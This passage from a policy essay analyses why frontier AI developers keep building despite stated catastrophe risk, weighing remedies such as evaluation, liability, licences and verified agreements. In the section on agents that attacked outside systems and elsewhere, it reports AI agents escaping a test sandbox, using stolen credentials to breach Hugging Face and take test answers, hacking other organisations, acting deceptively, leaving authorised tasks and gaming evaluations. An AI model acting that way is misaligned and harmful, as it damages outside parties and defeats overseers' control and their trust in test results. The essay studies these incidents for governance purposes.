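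The companies' lobbying gives the critics better evidence. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In October 2026, a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

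This suggests that self-interest affects which rules the companies want, but a person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer rules that suit their employer. Trent also accepts that AI agents and self-improving AI pose real dangers. The evidence that leaders invented their fear to sell AI is much weaker than the evidence that they have found that fear useful.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

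Conduct is usually harder to fake than interview answers. According to the earlier predictions, a developer with a belief gap should stop if it accepts enough evidence of danger. Several companies received some evidence of danger in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Nolan, two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

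Anthropic soon reported that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). People had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their abilities fully.

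How much these incidents should change a person's estimate depends on how surprising they are. Suppose someone thinks such an escape is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. An escape should then raise an estimate of 2% to about 6%, and an estimate of 20% to about 43%. With the thresholds used earlier and no rivals, the optimist keeps building because 6% is below their threshold of 10%, while the developer with the value gap stops because 43% is above their threshold of 30%. The reverse happens when the evidence is strong enough to persuade the optimist that the risk is 20%. A company that carries on after a serious incident may therefore have taken full account of it.

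### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped and restarted training several times. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. By 18 August OpenAI had halted two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on models it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

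Ten days later, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a larger model. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety framework. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the model two days later.

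OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The pauses count against the idea that OpenAI ignores signs of danger. They fit a belief gap, because a company might think the risk had become too high, add safeguards until it thought the risk was low again, and resume. But they don't rule out a high threshold. In the earlier example of a safety measure that halves the risk, the risk-tolerant developer would give up more of the benefit of success for it than the optimist would. So a company that spends a lot on precautions might still accept a large risk.

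The pause could also still reflect cost-shifting, because a company that cared only about its own losses would have had reasons to pause too. The breach increased OpenAI's legal exposure as well as its evidence of danger. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and in August Senator Bernie Sanders called it a clear violation of federal law.

The quick restarts are consistent with a fear of rivals. At the August briefing, Pachocki spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The new training run shows that OpenAI considered the remaining risk worth taking, but it is harder to interpret because someone with a low estimate of the risk, a high threshold for acceptable risk or a dangerous competitor could have made the same decision.

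The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that test results can stop a release. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. These traits are dangerous, but customers also wouldn't want them in an agent that handles their money or email, so ordinary concern for quality could also explain the decision.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. If the report is correct, OpenAI cut back one form of caution in the same month that it disclosed the breach.

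Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so he rejects the comparison to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, careful work can lower his 25% forecast, which is why a worried developer might respond to bad news with more safeguards instead of stopping. An outsider may doubt that careful work can lower it enough, and that disagreement would be about beliefs even if Amodei and the outsider gave the same figure for AI as a whole.

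### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

A developer that builds only because of its rivals should want a way for everyone to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

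The statement had 1,134 signatures that day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) in *STATEMENT*. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

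Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatures show that concern is widespread among prominent researchers, but not what the 90% or more of staff at each lab who didn't sign think.

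Signing favours the rival explanation, because the signers say that competition stops companies from slowing down and ask for a way to change that. But a company gives up little by supporting future tools, and one that wanted to race while looking careful could also sign.

The signers also disagree about the risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence. Mowshowitz quotes both in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ball added that most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Signers who would accept that have not said they would stop building.

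Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the statement was too soft. He said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. His argument is about how much risk is acceptable, and he thinks even 2% is too much.

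Other critics said that companies could stop on their own. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do. He argued that the danger had become great enough that stopping was rational even for one company alone, and that one company stopping makes it easier for others to follow. The earlier example in which both companies build supports his first point, since the cautious developer there did better by staying out. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to agree with Irving, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

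Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and quoted their companies' promises to stop if they could not control the danger. Those promises did not depend on Congress acting first, so he told the three men to keep them.

### Slowing down if others do

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both indicated that they would slow down if the others did. Semafor reported that both men suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. These remarks suggest that fear of rivals keeps them from slowing down, but they don't show how high a risk either man would accept without rivals.

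By September other leaders were making similar offers. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". But a public endorsement doesn't let one company check what another is doing. In the earlier example, a cautious developer facing a more dangerous rival held off building only when the chance that the rival would build was below 50%. A post on X is unlikely to lower that chance enough, especially when Musk also sells Anthropic data-centre capacity. No one has yet seen what these companies would do if their rivals verifiably stopped.

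Anthropic took some steps without waiting for other developers. In September it said it would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. At the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is the best evidence so far that competition doesn't dictate everything the company does. But a company can train a model and use it internally without selling it, so a pause in general release may reduce revenue while hardly slowing research, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier.

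### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise to use. A clause that relaxes a promise when rivals behave badly shows more specifically than a public remark how the company expects to respond.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) says that if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in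 damage. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause on adjusting safeguards when it appeared.

The clause is about added risk, and under the extended threshold rule, a developer whose rival will almost certainly build anyway should accept very little of it. Someone with ordinary values and a fear of rivals could therefore have written the clause. But OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and a company with a high threshold could dismiss increases that others would consider meaningful.

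The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release, so the company itself decided whether it had met its own condition for continuing. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

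Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The company dropped this commitment in a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

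An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table's last row describes a situation the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
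| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | None to delay |

This is very close to the extended threshold rule. Anthropic promises to act as though it were alone if no rival would build, but it promises much less if a dangerous rival probably would. No other document from a frontier developer fits the rival explanation as well.

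But the policy would also suit a company that wanted to keep building for other reasons. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is clear or strong enough, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. It also concedes that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". So it weakened its promise because of a forecast about its rivals. Someone with the same values could reject that forecast if they thought the rivals would respond to restraint.

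Even without the commitment, Anthropic can pause whenever it considers that appropriate, as it clarified in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the November pause shows that it sometimes will. Anthropic also promises reports explaining whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. A report that quantified both would come closer to revealing Anthropic's threshold for acceptable risk than anything its leaders have said.

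In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote more broadly that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. This too favours the rival explanation, but it is vaguer than the other two companies' clauses, since Google DeepMind doesn't say which competitors matter or how far it would relax its measures.

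### Different reasons inside one company

People with different views can work for the same developer and sign the same statement, as some of OpenAI's staff have. Ball is optimistic, provided people are moderately careful. Leo Gao, a researcher, believes that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that nobody will stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, thinks an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary.

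Suppose three directors all vote for their company to build an AI system, but for different reasons. The first estimates a 2% risk of catastrophe and would accept up to 10%. The second estimates 20% and would accept up to 30%, because most of the loss would fall on others. The third estimates 20% and would normally accept only 10%, but votes to build out of fear of a more dangerous rival.

If everyone accepts evidence that the risk is 20%, only the first director changes sides. If the directors have to bear the whole loss, only the second does, and if the rivals stop, only the third does. After any one of these changes, the company still builds by two votes to one. An observer who tested each change separately might conclude that the company had a valuation difference, because no single change stopped it from building, even though none of its directors has one.

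When the people most troubled by the risk resign, as Coxon did, those who remain are on average more willing to build, even if nobody has changed their mind.

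## Which remedies work against which gap

A law can stop one developer from building and have no effect on another. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit from success, a catastrophe harms it by 1 unit and everyone else by 8, and a regulator estimates the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Three developers want to build.

The cost-shifter agrees that the risk is 20% but counts only its own loss. Building is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to it, so it builds. If it had to bear the whole loss of 9, building would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, and it would stop.

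The optimist also counts only its own loss, but it estimates the risk at 2%. Because it thinks it is unlikely ever to have to pay, full liability lowers its value of building only from 0.96 to 0.80, and it still builds.

The regulator could instead charge each developer, before it starts, for the harm the regulator expects others to suffer, which is 20% of 8, or 1.6. The charge no longer depends on the optimist's estimate of the risk. Building is now worth −1.0 to the cost-shifter and −0.64 to the optimist, so neither builds. Persuading the optimist that the risk is 20% would stop it only if it also had to bear the outside loss. Otherwise it would still gain 0.6 from building, like the cost-shifter.

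The enthusiast accepts the 20% risk estimate and already counts everyone's loss, but it values success at 10. Building is worth 8 − 1.8, or 6.2, and full liability doesn't change that. The advance charge lowers it to 4.6. To stop the enthusiast, a charge would have to exceed 6.2, nearly four times the harm the regulator expects. A limit that other people set, such as a ban on building anything with a risk above 10%, does stop it.

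The table shows how much building is worth to each developer. A positive number means that it builds.

| Developer | No remedy | Full liability | Charge of 1.6 in advance | Accepts the 20% estimate | Accepts it and is fully liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-shifter | 0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Optimist | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.64 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Enthusiast | 6.20 | 6.20 | 4.60 | 6.20 | 6.20 |

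### Evaluation and shared evidence

Better evidence is the obvious remedy for a belief gap, and it can move either estimate, since the regulator's 20% may be wrong rather than the developer's 2%. Independent evaluators can test a company's models without relying on the company's own account. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough before going ahead. It also sets out the developer's reasoning step by step, so a critic can identify which step fails instead of only saying that 2% sounds too low.

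Sharing incident data can matter as much as testing. Suppose three companies each estimate the risk of catastrophe at 2%, and each has had one escape of the kind described earlier, which is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A company that knows only about its own escape should raise its estimate to about 6%. A company that knows about all three should raise it to about 36%. This assumes the escapes are independent. If all three came from the same flaw in a shared testing tool, the second and third add little evidence.

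An estimate of 36% would stop a developer with a threshold of 10%, but not the optimist in the example, which bears only a ninth of the loss and so has a threshold of 50%. The optimist would stop only after a fourth independent escape, which would raise its estimate to 62%. Evidence therefore works better when developers also bear more of the loss.

Tests can mislead too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Suppose that 95% of safe models pass a test, but so do 80% of dangerous ones. A developer that saw a 20% chance that its model was dangerous should then lower that estimate only to about 17% after a pass. If it treated the pass as proof of safety, it would greatly underestimate the risk.

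Evaluators also need an incentive to test thoroughly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. Each regulator either pays for good testing or saves the money and detects nothing, and the companies see which it has chosen before they decide how safe to be. In this model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to sustain good testing. A good regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators then stop investing in good tests, and the unsafe behaviour returns.

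Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government must be able to tell when a regulator has missed something, so it still needs its own expertise even if it relies on private evaluators. In their model, effective regulators also delay useful technology for little gain if the real risk is low and safety precautions slow companies down a lot.

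### Liability, insurance and advance charges

Liability is a suitable remedy for cost-shifting because it makes the developer count losses that would otherwise fall on other people. But nobody can collect damages after extinction, and even after a disaster that most people survive, the damages could exceed everything the company owns. In the example, the cost-shifter stops only if it expects to pay for more than 3 of the 8 that others would lose, so it still builds if bankruptcy limits the payment to 2.

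Lawmakers could avoid this problem by adding a surcharge to the damages for smaller accidents. Suppose that a serious but survivable accident is twice as likely as a catastrophe and carries a surcharge of 4. The cost-shifter puts the probability of such an accident at 40%, so it expects to pay 1.6, and building is worth −1.0. The optimist puts the probability at 4% and expects to pay 0.16, so building is worth 0.80. Both results are the same as under full liability, and courts could collect the money. The surcharge doesn't fix the optimist's problem, though, because a developer that thinks an accident is unlikely expects to pay little.

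Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. An insurer that estimated a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident would charge more than $2 billion a year, however confident the developer was. But premiums can reflect only the disasters that insurers expect to survive. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it could sell that cover for almost nothing.

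The effect of liability also depends on the legal standard. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that an AI company should be liable when its carelessness causes harm, and that new regulation should add to this liability, not replace it. But under a fault-based rule, a company that took every reasonable precaution and still left a 20% risk would owe nothing. Building would be worth 0.6 to the cost-shifter, the same as with no liability. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would cover the remaining risk. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

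An advance charge doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs or on anyone surviving to collect it, but it would have to be very large. At the American value of $10 million per life, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, so a charge of $100 billion would cover an extinction risk of only about one in 800,000. Even if a regulator valued each life at just $100,000, the charge for a 1% risk of extinction would be $8 trillion, about four times Anthropic's valuation. A charge that fully reflected the risks some developers state themselves would therefore act as a ban.

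A charge can also be too high if it ignores what other people would gain. In the example, the developer receives the whole benefit of success. If success also brought everyone else 3, building would be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 9, or 1.4, to everyone combined, yet a charge of 1.6 would still stop the cost-shifter. The regulator ought to subtract the expected benefit to others, 2.4, which would reduce the charge to zero. But every developer would then have a reason to promise benefits to others, such as cures, and the regulator would have to judge how believable those promises were.

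### Licences and risk limits

Evidence of risk won't stop the enthusiast, who already accepts it. Liability won't either, if it covers only losses the enthusiast already counts. To stop the enthusiast, other people have to apply their own threshold for acceptable risk, which they can do by requiring a licence to train or release powerful models and refusing one when the risk exceeds a publicly set limit.

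Proposals to regulate frontier models usually borrow from aviation. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares these models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they fly. Under its proposal, a qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block the model's deployment.

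In November 2026 Anthropic's CEO went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. The wider power matters because the AI agents that attacked outside systems in the summer did so during tests. But the ground for blocking a model is "an unacceptable risk to the public", which doesn't specify a number. If the officials who interpret that phrase use the industry's threshold for acceptable risk instead of the public's, a licence won't close the value gap.

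With a low enough limit, regulators can reject a developer's plans without deciding whose risk estimate is right. Suppose legislators chose 1%, a risk that half of the Australians surveyed would refuse. The optimist would exceed the limit even on its own estimate of 2%, so it wouldn't matter whether the true figure was 2% or 20%. The dispute over estimates matters only when the limit lies between them. But a limit would give developers a reason to report lower estimates, and regulators can't measure a 1% risk of something that has never happened. In practice, they would have to rely on tests and required safeguards, and hope that these kept the risk below the limit.

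Licensing gives officials power over companies they may dislike. Amodei therefore wants to limit the grounds on which officials can block a model and to protect against political favouritism. Licensing, like other regulation, also tends to favour large companies.

### Agreements that rivals can check

A developer that builds only because it fears a rival needs to know what the rival will do. The other remedies can backfire here if they apply to only one developer. For example, the earlier developer estimates its own risk at 20% and faces a rival with a 30% risk and a 90% chance of building. Building is worth −1.0 to it and abstaining −1.8. If it treats an advance charge of 1.6 as a plain cost, the value of building falls to −2.6 and it abstains. If the regulator can't charge the rival too, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 20% to 27%.

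Even imperfect inspections can help. This developer will abstain once the rival's chance of building falls below 50%, so inspectors would have to catch and stop the rival only about 44% of the time. With three such rivals acting independently, inspectors would have to stop each one about 77% of the time, because one undetected builder would spoil the agreement.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of an agreement to stop when a model proves dangerous. In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In another, developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause. In a third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The shared auditor also helps against belief gaps, because every company gets the same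 evidence at the same time.

Competition law is an obstacle to the versions that rely on agreement. Companies that jointly decide to hold back better products look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), people at frontier developers worry that working together will attract antitrust regulators, and Anthropic has asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are allowed. Critics see a danger in loosening the law, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

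Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader best. This is a good reason for a government to set the pace instead of the companies, though it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong. If a government set the pace, the companies would not need a private agreement.

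Governments, like developers, have rivals. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies can't contain a danger on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and inspections modelled on arms control, which had to work between enemies. Amodei also favours limiting China's ability to compete by controlling chip exports and remote access to data centres. Such controls don't require a rival's consent and could lower the chance that it builds dangerous AI, but they may also make it less willing to sign an agreement.

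### Whose estimate to use

The advance charge assumed that the regulator's 20% was the right number to use. Economists have studied a similar problem in financial markets, where people with conflicting beliefs trade. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) illustrates it with a bet between two economists, Joe and Bob, about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial. The loser pays the winner $100, and they split the $50 cost of replacing the pillow, which they have to cut open to settle the bet. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25, or $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

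An observer can therefore call the bet wasteful without knowing what is in the pillow. In a 2014 paper, Brunnermeier and colleagues turn this into a general test. They call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every belief held by the people involved and every weighted average of those beliefs. The test doesn't require deciding who is right, but it leaves many outcomes unranked.

Building AI is often one of those outcomes. In the example, the combined benefit to everyone is 1 and the loss is 9, so building is worth +0.80 at a risk of 2% and −1.0 at 20%, and the test gives no answer. It would reject building if all the estimates lay between 12% and 25%, above the 10% break-even point. But expert estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and the lowest are around 0.1%, so the test would reject building only for people with thresholds below that.

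A government could combine the estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 2% and 20% is 11%, just above the break-even point, so building is worth −0.1. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for numbers that differ by large factors, is 6.3%, so building is worth about +0.4. Neither method is obviously wrong. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines how a policymaker who suspects that people's beliefs are distorted should choose among those beliefs, but any such method depends on some view about which distortions are likely.

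In finance, excessive optimism can call for looser rules as well as stricter ones. *Prudential Policy with Distorted Beliefs* (Dávila and Walther, 2022) shows that limits on how much companies may borrow should be tighter if lenders are too optimistic, or if both lenders and investors are, but looser if only investors are. This result doesn't carry over directly to AI, but it shows that a regulator needs to know whose optimism is distorting which decision. In the remedy example, the developer's optimism weakens liability but doesn't affect the size of the advance charge.

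#### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. The charge of 1.6 isn't paternalistic because it covers only harm to others, but for the same reason it doesn't correct the developer's mistakes about its own interests. Suppose the optimist would gain 2 from success instead of 1. It would value building at 1.94, so it would pay the 1.6 and build, expecting a net gain of 0.34, even though the regulator thinks everyone combined would lose 0.2.

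To stop the optimist from building, the regulator would have to add a further charge. The regulator thinks building is worth only 1.4 to the optimist, because a catastrophe would hurt the optimist too, and an extra 0.54 would correct the optimist's overestimate. Taken alone, this extra charge is paternalistic, but it is easier to defend than a tax on sugary drinks because the optimist's mistake about its own future also endangers everyone else.

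Overriding the enthusiast requires a different argument, because a strong desire for cures or scientific knowledge can't be false the way a belief can. The argument is that most of the lives at stake belong to people who never agreed to the risk. The same argument applies to regulators, who would be imposing their own values if they set a risk threshold that the public didn't share.

#### When the regulator is wrong

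Stopping the optimist forfeits 0.80 if the true risk is 2%, and letting the optimist build loses 1.0 if it is 20%. A regulator that is sure the risk is either 2% or 20% should therefore stop the optimist if it is at least 45% confident in its own figure of 20%.

Regulators may know less than the companies. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

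A government can also be more optimistic than a developer. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried that America might lose the race to China. If a regulator with a similar outlook estimated the risk at 0.1%, the advance charge would be 0.008. The cost-shifter, who believes the risk is 20%, would pay it and build. Basing the charge on the higher of the two estimates would fix that case, but it would also reward developers for hiding their fears.

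### What current measures would change

Most measures that companies and governments adopted or proposed in 2026 deal with information. A few deal with rivals, and hardly any deal with value gaps.

The first of three steps Amodei proposed in September is to embed outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside each frontier developer. With roughly the access of an employee, they would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors already work this way inside some banks. The evaluators could correct a belief gap and also give rivals a reason to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that the second use may be more valuable, because rivals in the models can stop in time if they quickly see each other stop.

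The other two steps involve rivals. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without adequate checks, and their governments would help where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

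Amodei's November principles for legislation keep the evaluators and add risk assessments, compulsory testing, the power to block models, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. As a first step, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future ones, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei doesn't offer these delays as a substitute for law. Stanton reports that he warned that one company acting carelessly could endanger the public, even if most of the others were careful.

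He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he meant it, evidence could lead his company to stop, which makes independent evaluation more useful there than at a company run by an enthusiast. But a risk can be far too high for the public long before anyone concludes that AI can't be built safely.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, relies on companies checking themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

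*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies accepted in December for these promises. By 31 December each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

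An auditor could discover that a company underestimates a danger. But each company hires its own auditor and may prefer a less thorough one. Bova and colleagues' payment scheme is meant to solve this problem. The accord also has the signatories meet regularly to agree on standards, which could ease their fear of each other a little. All six signatories are American, so the accord gives them no assurance about China.

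State laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

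| Measure | Reason for building that it mainly addresses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei's first step) | Belief gap, and rival pressure if other companies join | Only Anthropic has made the commitment Amodei describes |
| Coordination among democracies (second step) | Rival pressure | Competition law, and rivals elsewhere |
| Global coordination (third step) | Rival pressure between states | Verification and distrust |
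| Power to block models (November principles) | Valuation difference and cost-shifting | A proposal, with no stated risk limit |
| White House accord | Belief gap | Voluntary, with auditors the companies hire |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Belief gap | Developers disclose risks but may still take them |
| Illinois audit law | Belief gap | Audits begin in 2028 |

The state laws could also help a little against cost-shifting. A published safety framework or an incident report may give victims evidence for a lawsuit, and a company that breaks its own published rules will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. But none of the measures in the table includes full liability or an advance charge, the remedies that change a cost-shifter's decision in the example.

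### Acting before anyone knows the reason

A government rarely knows why a developer is building AI, and one company may have several reasons at once. This matters more for some remedies than for others.

| Remedy | Developers it can stop | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, safety cases and incident data | Those that underestimate the risk and count most of the loss | The developer has a value gap or explains the evidence away | Cheap, but passed tests can reassure people wrongly |
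| Liability | Cost-shifters that accept the risk estimate | The developer is an optimist, or nobody can collect | Companies may hold back useful products |
| Advance charges | Cost-shifters and optimists | The developer is an enthusiast, or the regulator's estimate is too low | Blocks good projects if the estimate is too high |
| Licences and risk limits | Every developer they cover | Rivals lie beyond their reach, or officials accept too much risk | Delay, political power and an advantage for large companies |
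| Verified agreements | Those that build because of rivals | The developer would build anyway | Less competition, and inspectors who see trade secrets |

Evaluation and incident reporting are useful whichever gap is present, because every other remedy needs a risk estimate or a way to check compliance, but they can't be relied on to stop a developer. An enforced limit on all rival developers is the most robust remedy because it doesn't depend on what any of them believes or wants. It would also do the most harm if the regulator were wrong, because it would withhold cures from people who need them now.

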